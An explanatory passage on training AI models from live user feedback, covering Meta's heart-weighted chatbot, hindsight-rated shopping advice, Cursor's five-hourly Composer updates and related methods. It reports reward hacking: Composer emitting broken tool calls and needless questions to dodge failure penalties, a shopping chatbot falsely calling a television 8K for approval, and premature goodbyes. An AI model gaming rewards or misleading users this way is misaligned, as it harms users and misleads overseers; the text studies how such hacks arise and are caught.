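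OpenAI dealt with related problems in an October update. The *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* reports that work with more than 170 mental health experts reduced inadequate responses in sensitive conversations by 65% to 80%. OpenAI also introduced a test for emotional reliance on the chatbot.

Some users complained that GPT-5 was cold. Hill and Valentino-DeVries reported that in October Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, told staff that the safer version wasn't connecting with users. A memo set a goal of 5% more daily users by the end of the year. In December, according to Schechner and colleagues, Altman asked employees to improve ChatGPT through "better use of user signals". This approach had greatly increased the number of daily users, and he thought the company had dealt with its worst effects.

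Schechner and colleagues add that early versions of GPT-4o trained heavily on user signals improved little on OpenAI's own tests of science and reasoning. Those signals seem to have made the model more appealing without making it much more capable. An appealing manner can be valuable, for example if it helps people keep studying, but the number of daily users does not show whether people return for that kind of benefit or for flattery.

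User numbers remained a target for OpenAI. In April 2026, Bloomberg's *OpenAI Misses Its Own User and Sales Goals, WSJ Reports* (2026) relayed a Wall Street Journal report that ChatGPT had missed the company's goal of one billion weekly users by the end of 2025. A business target can influence which version a company chooses to release, as daily return rates did with HH, even though it is not a training reward.

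### Meta's live test of different weights

Meta has published the kind of comparison that OpenAI's account lacks. As described earlier, Han and colleagues trained three copies of a chatbot that differed only in the weight given to hearts, the reaction users can add to a reply. Differences between the copies are therefore good evidence of that weight's effect.

They chose hearts because people who gave more of them on their first day were more likely to be active in the second week. A rise of 10 percentage points in the share of replies with a heart was associated with 8% higher odds of returning, compared with 5% for thumbs up. The analysis adjusted for how much people used the chatbot on the first day. Even so, people who already liked the chatbot may be more likely both to give hearts and to return, in which case earning more hearts would not bring more people back.

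Because hearts are rare, the researchers built a training set of a million logged replies in which 10% had one. An 8-billion-parameter model learned to predict hearts from the reply and up to ten earlier turns. When they checked it against live tests of ten earlier chatbots, its predicted scores had a correlation of 0.95 with changes in the rate of hearts. But none of those chatbots had been trained to get hearts, and a reward model can be accurate on ordinary replies and still make errors that a policy learns to exploit. The model was also poor at distinguishing true answers from false ones.

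At the lower weight on hearts, the helpfulness score fell by 4% and hearts rose by 9.7%, though that rise is uncertain, with a 95% confidence interval from about 1% to 19%. At the higher weight, helpfulness fell by 16% and hearts rose by 28% (95% confidence interval about 19% to 37%). The largest gains came in role-play, relationship support and companionship.

Han and colleagues also found that the share of replies containing "bye" rose from 0.7% to 2.0% at the lower weight and 2.8% at the higher one. In the logged conversations, such replies had been twice as likely as others to get a heart, because people often give one as they leave. One user typed gibberish twice and got a goodbye each time. Both versions trained for hearts also produced about half as many closing questions, such as "How can I help you further?"

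Training for approval therefore made Meta's chatbot end conversations too early, while OpenAI's testers thought HH prolonged them too readily. The effect seems to depend on when people express their approval. A reward based on the number of turns, like the measure XiaoIce's designers used, would have penalised the farewells of Meta's chatbot but encouraged it to prolong conversations too much.

The researchers suggest counting hearts only when a reply also scores high for helpfulness, instead of adding the two scores. In the business-plan example, a minimum of 0.7 on the main reward would exclude the flattering reply however much users liked it. This method depends on how reliably the main reward gives bad advice a low score. The published results of the live test cover hearts but not retention, so they don't show whether Meta's more cheerful chatbot brought more people back.

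### Rating advice before and after its consequences

Meta varied how much users' reactions counted, but not when users gave them. Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025) tested the effect of timing in *RLHS* (reinforcement learning from hindsight simulation). They trained chatbots to advise shoppers and varied only whether the rating came before or after the shopper learned how the purchase had turned out.

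In each conversation, a customer considered three products and needed one particular feature, such as 8K resolution in a television. The chatbot could see every product's features, but the customer had to ask about them. The customer then bought one of the three products or nothing.

The researchers measured the customer's actual benefit, which they called true utility. Buying nothing scored 0, and buying a product without the required feature scored −1. Buying a suitable product scored the price of the cheapest suitable one divided by the price paid. If two 8K televisions cost $1,438 and $1,860, buying the first scored 1 and buying the second 0.77.

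Llama-3.1-70B, a language model, played the customer. It also acted as the judge, comparing conversations with two shops' chatbots and choosing the better service. With immediate feedback, it chose straight after the conversations. With hindsight, it first learned whether the product it had bought had the required feature. The researchers collected 10,000 such comparisons for training and trained small Llama models with both DPO and PPO. These are the results for the 7-billion-parameter model, with both measures running from −1 to 1:

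| Training method | Feedback | Satisfaction | True utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | Immediate | 0.95 | −0.51 |
| DPO | With hindsight | 0.35 | 0.18 |
| PPO | Immediate | 0.97 | −0.71 |
| PPO | With hindsight | 0.41 | 0.18 |

When the chatbot was trained on immediate feedback, customer satisfaction was almost perfect, but utility was −0.71, so customers would have done better to buy nothing. That figure means that at least 71% of them bought something that lacked the feature they needed. In one conversation, this chatbot recommended the cheapest television as an 8K model, although its listing did not give the resolution. The chatbot trained with hindsight recommended the cheapest television that had 8K.

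PPO did more damage than DPO when trained with the same kind of feedback. This fits Williams and colleagues' argument that stronger training methods exploit a flawed reward more effectively, though comparing two methods on one model provides limited evidence. Hindsight feedback also raised utility in simulated restaurant recommendations and course advice.

### Two hundred human shoppers

Liang and colleagues then recruited 200 Americans online. Half used a chatbot trained with immediate feedback and half used one trained with hindsight. Both were 8-billion-parameter models trained with DPO. Participants rated the service, learned whether their purchase met the requirement, and rated the service again. Buyers could then keep the product or return it, and the researchers used this choice to measure regret.

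| Measure | Trained with immediate feedback | Trained with hindsight |
|---|---|---|
| Rating before the outcome (1 to 5) | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Rating after the outcome (1 to 5) | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| True utility (−1 to 1) | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Regret | 64% | 23% |

The first row helps explain how a harmful update can pass an A/B test. Before people knew the outcome, the two ratings differed by 0.05, about a third of the typical error in a comparison of this size. A company that looked only at those ratings would have had no reason to prefer the honest chatbot. Among people who used the chatbot trained with immediate feedback, the first rating did not correlate significantly with how well the purchase served them.

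The study tested people's reactions to the finished chatbots, but the training feedback came from a language model. In a separate check on ten training scenarios, the model's preferred shop matched the majority choice of 30 people every time. That is encouraging, but ten matches out of ten would occur about 11% of the time even if the true rate of agreement were 80%. The main study was also artificial, with only ten scenarios, prewritten replies and no real purchases.

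### Why hindsight reduces the incentive to please

A chatbot can raise an immediate rating by helping someone make a better choice, or by making them expect too much from a bad one. Hindsight takes away most of the reward for false expectations. In simplified form, the two values are

value expected now = Σ b(s | reply) U(s, purchase)

value with hindsight = Σ P(s) U(s, purchase)

Here s is a possible state of the world, such as the television having or lacking 8K, and U is the customer's utility. The customer's belief b depends on the chatbot's reply. The probability P comes from a world model, a program that predicts outcomes, and Liang and colleagues do not give this model the reply as input.

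Suppose none of the three televisions has 8K. If the chatbot admits this, the customer buys nothing, and the value is 0 both as expected now and in hindsight. If it claims that one of them has 8K, the customer might be 95% sure that it does and buy it. The customer then expects a value of 0.95 × 1 − 0.05 × 1 = 0.90, so immediate feedback rewards the lie. In hindsight, the customer sees that the television lacks 8K and the value is −1, so the honest reply gets the higher reward. The reply can still affect the hindsight value by changing what the customer buys, which is how good advice ought to earn its reward.

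But hindsight removes only part of the incentive to mislead. Liang and colleagues describe a customer who wanted the cheapest dishwasher with adjustable racks. The chatbot trained with hindsight mentioned only a $950 model, although a $770 model also had them. The customer bought the $950 model and found that it had adjustable racks, but hindsight did not reveal the cheaper alternative. A customer who buys nothing learns even less, so a chatbot that talks people out of a good purchase may never receive a bad rating for it. The judge also still remembers the conversation, so a friendly manner may continue to earn reward regardless of the outcome.

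In another version, the researchers gave the judge full information about the outcomes, which brought satisfaction and utility closer together. That is possible for a shop with three products and a table of features, but someone deciding whether to leave a job will never see how the other choice would have gone.

### Wrong forecasts and later effects

Simulated consequences help only if they resemble real ones. Liang and colleagues tried replacing the much larger model that predicted outcomes with the 7-billion-parameter model behind the chatbot. With PPO, utility was 0.12, slightly below the 0.18 with the larger model but far above −0.71. They argue that the chatbot has no incentive to distort the forecasts, because its replies do not affect them.

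That removes one way for a policy to get undeserved reward, but it can also get undeserved reward from a forecasting error it did not cause. Suppose a world model predicts that 80% of people who leave their jobs to start a company will succeed, when only 20% will. If success counts as 1 and failure as −1, encouraging people to resign has a simulated value of 0.6 and a real value of −0.6. Training would make the chatbot give this advice more often, just as a service agent can learn replies that work only with a simulated customer. In the shopping experiment, the forecast concerned a fact in a product listing, so the result is weak evidence of how well the method would work for advice about health or relationships.

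Even an accurate forecast must stop after some number of steps, N. Liang and colleagues prove that the resulting error shrinks as N grows, at a rate that depends on the discount factor, γ. If every reward lies between 0 and 1, the share of the maximum return that falls outside the simulation is γᴺ⁺¹. After 50 steps, this share is about 0.5% when γ is 0.9, but 60% when γ is 0.99. A simulation that ends after a week could capture disappointment with a purchase, which can appear within a day, but the rating would leave out most of the harm from dependence on a chatbot, which may take months to develop.

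Advice can also change the person who later rates it. Rating advice in hindsight then rewards any influence that people come to approve of, the same weakness that Carroll and colleagues found in judging outcomes by the user's final preferences.

A company could avoid relying on forecasts by asking real users, weeks or months later, how its advice had worked out. It would get fewer answers, and people who had stopped using the product might not reply. The answers would also come late. OpenAI made five major updates to GPT-4o in the model's first year in ChatGPT, so by the time OpenAI learned how year-old advice had turned out, it would have updated the model several times.

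## Cursor's coding assistant, retrained on its users every five hours

Cursor makes a code editor with an assistant called Composer, a language model that reads a programmer's files, runs commands and edits code. *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, by Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, describes a 2026 system that turns users' reactions into rewards and can release a new version of Composer every five hours.

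Each round starts with a checkpoint that Cursor serves to users. The company collects billions of tokens from their sessions, converts users' reactions into rewards and adjusts all the model's parameters. It then tests the new checkpoint on several benchmarks, including CursorBench, a set of tasks from its own engineers' work. If nothing has become significantly worse, Cursor releases the new checkpoint to users and the next round begins.

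The state is the conversation and the code, and the actions include messages, edits and tool calls (instructions to run a command or open a file). Cursor has not published the full reward, but part of it depends on the edits Composer makes. The horizon is short, because users usually react within an hour of a suggested edit.

Composer first trains in simulated coding environments. Jackson and colleagues argue that a computer is much easier to simulate than the person using it, so live training removes the largest source of error. In Sequoia Capital's *How Cursor Trained Composer on Fireworks*, Cursor's Federico Cassano says models sometimes recognise a fake environment and try tricks there to get more reward.

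### Why the data has to be fresh

After an update, the logged sessions come from an older policy, so training on them needs a correction like the one in YouTube's recommender. That correction is harder for long replies. If an update makes each of 1,000 tokens 1% more likely, the importance weight for the whole reply is 1.01¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 21,000.

Training on old data can also push a change too far. Suppose users like shorter explanations, up to a point. Training on logs from a long-winded version would keep rewarding shorter replies even after they had become short enough. Fresh logs would show that users had stopped liking the change. Jackson and colleagues give this risk as one reason for the five-hour cycle. Another reason is that the reward is noisy even with fresh data, so each update already needs a large batch.

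Cursor had already used the approach on Tab, which suggests a programmer's next edit and handles over 400 million requests a day. Jackson, Kravtsov and Jain report in *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL* that releasing a Tab checkpoint and collecting data for the next step took 1.5 to 2 hours.

### What improved in the live test

Cursor tested the method on Composer 1.5 with an A/B test:

| Measure | Change |
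|---|---|
| Composer's edits stay in the code | +2.28% |
| User sends a dissatisfied follow-up | −3.13% |
| Waiting time | −10.3% |

All three measures improved, and two of them track what users did, not what a model predicted they would do. But Cursor gives no sample sizes or margins of error, so it is hard to judge how precisely these small changes were measured. The first two measures are also probably close to the training reward, which makes them weaker evidence of better code than an independent review would be.

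### A broken tool call that cost nothing

Composer sometimes produces a broken tool call, for example one that is badly formed. Cursor at first dropped these examples from training, so they could never bring a negative reward. Composer therefore learned to produce broken calls on tasks it was likely to fail.

Suppose success earns 1 and failure costs 1. An attempt with probability p of success is worth

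p × 1 − (1 − p) × 1 = 2p − 1

With a 20% chance of success, the attempt has an expected reward of −0.6. A broken call gets a reward of 0, so the model does better by breaking the call whenever its chance of success is below one half.

The threshold can be even higher. Training compares each reward with a baseline, and dropping an example has the same effect as giving it a reward equal to the baseline, because neither moves the policy. If Composer succeeds on 70% of all requests, its average reward is 0.4. With that average as the baseline, Composer has an incentive to break the call on every request where its chance of success is below 70%. A separate, accurate baseline for each request would remove the incentive, but a live request normally happens only once, so there are no other attempts to calculate it from. Cursor has not said which baseline it uses.

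Cursor fixed the problem by counting broken calls as failures. A broken call then gets a reward of −1, which is lower than the expected reward of an attempt with any chance of success. If that chance is 20%, an attempt gets −0.6 on average, so Composer should try.

Cursor deliberately uses the same arithmetic in Tab. In a simplified version of Tab's reward, an accepted suggestion earns 0.75, a rejected one earns −0.25, and showing nothing earns 0. A suggestion with probability p of acceptance has an expected reward of p − 0.25, so Tab should show nothing when that probability is below 25%. This helps the programmer, because an unwanted suggestion is an interruption. A broken tool call, however, lets Composer avoid the penalty for failure without helping the user.

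A customer-service assistant developed a similar habit of avoidance. *CARE* (Jiang, Lei and colleagues, 2026) describes retraining an assistant for Keeta, the food-delivery business of the Chinese company Meituan, on its own mistakes. After training on pairs of wrong and corrected decisions, the assistant began handing customers to a human immediately and passed only 15.1% of simulated cases. A different training method using the same corrections kept the pass rate at 94.1%.

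### Questions in place of edits

In the second hack, Composer learned to ask a clarifying question when an edit was risky, since it couldn't be penalised for code it hadn't written. This was harder to recognise as a hack because Cursor wants Composer to ask when a request is ambiguous, and CollabLLM showed how useful such questions can be. According to Jackson and colleagues, a quirk in the reward meant the incentive to ask never reversed, and the rate of editing fell steeply. They noticed the fall through monitoring and changed the reward, after which the rate stabilised.

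Cursor has not published the change, but made-up figures can illustrate what it has to achieve. Suppose an edit scores 1 if the user keeps it and −1 if the user undoes it, while a question scores 0. A risky edit has a 40% chance of being kept, and a useful answer from the user would raise that to 90%. The revised reward subtracts 0.1 for each question and 0.5 if Composer never makes the edit.

| What Composer does | Original reward | Revised reward |
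|---|---|---|
| Edits at once | −0.2 | −0.2 |
| Asks a useful question, then edits | 0.8 | 0.7 |
| Asks a useless question, then edits | −0.2 | −0.3 |
| Asks a question and never edits | 0 | −0.6 |

When a useful question exists, asking it and then editing scores highest under both rewards. When none does, the original reward scores asking and never editing highest, while the revised one scores editing right away highest. A longer horizon alone would not fix this, because the original column already counts the whole conversation. The penalties must also be moderate, or Composer will make reckless edits to avoid them. Cursor's *Composer 2 Technical Report* (2026) describes a separate test for over-eager editing, which checks whether the model leaves the code alone when a user has only asked a question.

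This hack could even improve the first measure in the A/B test, if that measure is the share of edits that users keep. Suppose users make 50 easy requests and 50 risky ones, and they keep 90% of the edits on easy requests and half of those on risky ones. If Composer edits every time, users keep 70 of 100 edits. If it edits only on the easy requests, they keep 45 of 50. The share rises from 70% to 90%, but the number of useful edits falls by more than a third.

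Tab's published results allow a rough check for this problem. The new model made 21% fewer suggestions, and its acceptance rate was 28% higher than the old model's in relative terms. If both figures cover the same amount of work, the number of accepted suggestions rose by about 1% (0.79 × 1.28 ≈ 1.01). Tab therefore seems to have cut unwanted suggestions without losing useful ones. A similar check on Composer would need the number of edits as well as the share that survived.

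### Do live users expose reward hacking?

Jackson and colleagues accept that live training gives a model more to exploit, including faults in how Cursor collects data and turns it into rewards. But they argue that hacks are harder to get away with. A model that cheats in a simulation gets a higher score, whereas real users trying to get something done will object, so each attempted hack "becomes a bug report".

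Cursor's examples support this only in part. Users who met a broken tool call may well have been annoyed, but Cursor was discarding those training examples, so the annoyance didn't affect the reward. In the second case, real use did produce the evidence, a falling rate of editing, but engineers had to be watching a figure other than the reward to notice it.

Engineers can also find and correct bad habits in simulated training. During Composer 2's simulated training, Cursor noticed the model leaving long passages of reasoning in code comments and sometimes using only the terminal instead of its other tools. The company added rewards to discourage such behaviour. Live users, however, can reveal problems that nobody thought to simulate.

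Users are much less help with faults they can't see, and Wen and colleagues found that programmers do miss faults. Suppose users keep 80% of careful edits and 85% of edits that look neater but contain a security hole one time in ten. With a reward of 1 for an edit kept and −1 for one undone, the careful edits average 0.6 and the neater ones 0.7. Training therefore favours the neater ones, and finding a hole six months later is too late to affect the reward.

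Users also can't report a hack they like. The simulated therapy patients who rewarded harmful replies are one example, and the cheerful goodbyes of Meta's chatbot are a milder one with real people. Han and colleagues found the goodbyes by reading the chatbot's replies, which they say does not scale. They also say a reward defined by users is harder to interpret than one that researchers write, which makes it harder to predict what a model will learn from it.

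In another Meta project, *CharacterFlywheel*, Nie, Guan and colleagues (2026) trained 15 generations of chatbots that play characters on Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger. They found users' reactions so noisy that they relied mainly on paid annotators for the reward. In week-long A/B tests, seven of eight new versions increased engagement. Version 12 had scored well on the model that predicted users' preferences, but engagement fell when people used it. The live test exposed a fault in the reward model, which supports Cursor's argument. But because the test measured engagement, it would not expose a version that raised engagement by making people dependent.

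Frequent releases can also hide a gradual decline. If each checkpoint edits 1% less often than the last, comparing the two will probably show nothing alarming, but at four releases a day the editing rate falls by a third in ten days. Developers therefore need to compare new checkpoints with a fixed older version as well as the latest one.

The Keeta system instead looks for failures without waiting for users to complain. A separate, more powerful model inspects conversations around the clock, and further reviews confirm each failure. The same model then identifies whether the assistant, a tool or the written instructions caused it. People fix faulty tools and instructions, so the assistant is not trained to compensate for them. A person approves each release.

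Over five rounds, the share of the model's conversations with a confirmed failure fell from 6.42% to 1.97%, compared with 4.60% for GPT-5.4, the model it was replacing. Some of this improvement could come from the model learning what the inspector tends to flag. But customers' satisfaction also rose, from 4.6 percentage points below GPT-5.4's to 1.7 above, which suggests that the service did improve.

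### When a task takes hours

Jackson and colleagues expect programmers to give Composer longer tasks and check on it only every few hours. Feedback will then be rarer but clearer, because the user will judge a finished result instead of a single edit.

Rarer feedback could slow the cycle a great deal. If users gave Composer one six-hour task in place of every six one-hour tasks, Cursor would get a sixth as many rewards, each covering six times as many decisions. If noise grows in proportion to length, as it does in the simple case of one final reward, training would need six times as many tasks for an equally reliable update. Because each task also takes six times as long, collecting them would take 36 times as long, or about a week instead of five hours. Clearer feedback would shorten this, but if Cursor kept its five-hour cycle, it would still replace the checkpoint before a six-hour task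 finished.

In simulated training, Cursor reduces this mismatch by updating the model partway through a task, so that at least the later tokens come from a recent version. Composer also summarises its work when a task becomes too long for its memory. The final reward applies to both the summaries and the actions, so training favours summaries that keep the information needed later.

A single reward still doesn't show which decision caused a failure. In the talk *Recursive Model Improvement* (AI Engineer, 2026), Cursor's Lee Robinson proposes giving written feedback at a particular point in the task. If Composer calls a tool that doesn't exist, for example, a copy of the model receives a reminder of the available tools. Training then moves Composer's probabilities at that point towards the copy's. This assigns credit precisely, provided that whoever writes the feedback has correctly identified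 the mistake.

Longer tasks are already central to Cursor's work. *Introducing Grok 4.7* describes a model the company trained jointly with SpaceXAI, using reinforcement learning weighted towards problems that take many hours. The announcement reports benchmark results and does not mention training on live users.

### Learning from what users say next

Users often explain what is wrong with a reply, but that explanation is lost when feedback is reduced to a single number. In *The Era of Real-World Human Interaction*, Jin, Xu and colleagues (2025) describe reinforcement learning from human interaction (RLHI), a method they developed at Meta to use these explanations. They found that users in the WildChat conversations tried again with some feedback in 26.5% of their messages and expressed approval in only 1.25%.

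RLHI has two versions. In the first, the model rewrites an unsatisfactory reply using the user's next message, and DPO trains it to prefer the rewrite to the original. In the second, which also works when the user gives no feedback, the model writes 64 candidate replies. A reward model scores them using a summary of the user's preferences drawn from past conversations. Training then favours the highest-scoring candidate over the lowest-scoring one.

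The researchers trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama model and had OpenAI's o3 compare its replies with ChatGPT's original ones:

| Training | Overall win rate |
|---|---|
| None | 32.5% |
| Rewrites made without the user's feedback | 46.3% |
| Rewrites guided by the user's feedback | 52.0% |
| Reward model without the user's history | 47.9% |
| Reward model with the user's history | 51.3% |

Most of the improvement did not depend on information about the individual user. Rewriting without feedback achieved about 70% of the gain from guided rewrites, and the general reward model achieved about 80% of the gain from the personal one. The remaining gain is still useful. In a study, ten people preferred the two versions of RLHI to the untrained model 72.6% and 74.0% of the time, but they did not compare them with the more general methods.

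The raw feedback was also unreliable, because some users gave harmful feedback or contradicted their earlier requests. Guided rewrites raised the score on the test with users' conversations by 23.4 points with filtering, but by only 2.5 without it. Data from 1,268 users also worked better than the same amount from ten.

RLHI trained on a fixed set of old conversations, so the policy being trained could not affect the feedback it learned from. Jin and colleagues expect a continuous loop to bring major gains but have not tested one. Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *OpenClaw-RL*, built software for such a loop. It extracts a score and, where possible, a written correction from each user's next message. In tests with simulated users, it adapted to a user's preferences in about ten sessions.

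Tencent has tried a related idea with real programmers. In *Echo*, Dong, Liang and colleagues (2026) trained a code-completion model to produce the code that users eventually left in place, and the acceptance rate rose from 25.7% to 35.7%. The gain is larger than Cursor reported for Composer, though the tasks and measures differ. Because the model learns by imitation, it has no penalty to avoid, but it can copy mistakes that the programmers missed.

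Learning from later messages or edits can also teach an assistant to guess. Suppose a traveller asks for flights to Portland, the assistant lists flights to Oregon, and the traveller replies, "I meant Maine." Training on a rewrite based on that reply favours answering the original request with flights to Maine, although nothing in that request pointed there. The traveller's history might justify the guess, for example if all their earlier trips were to New England. Otherwise it would be better to teach the assistant to ask which Portland they mean.
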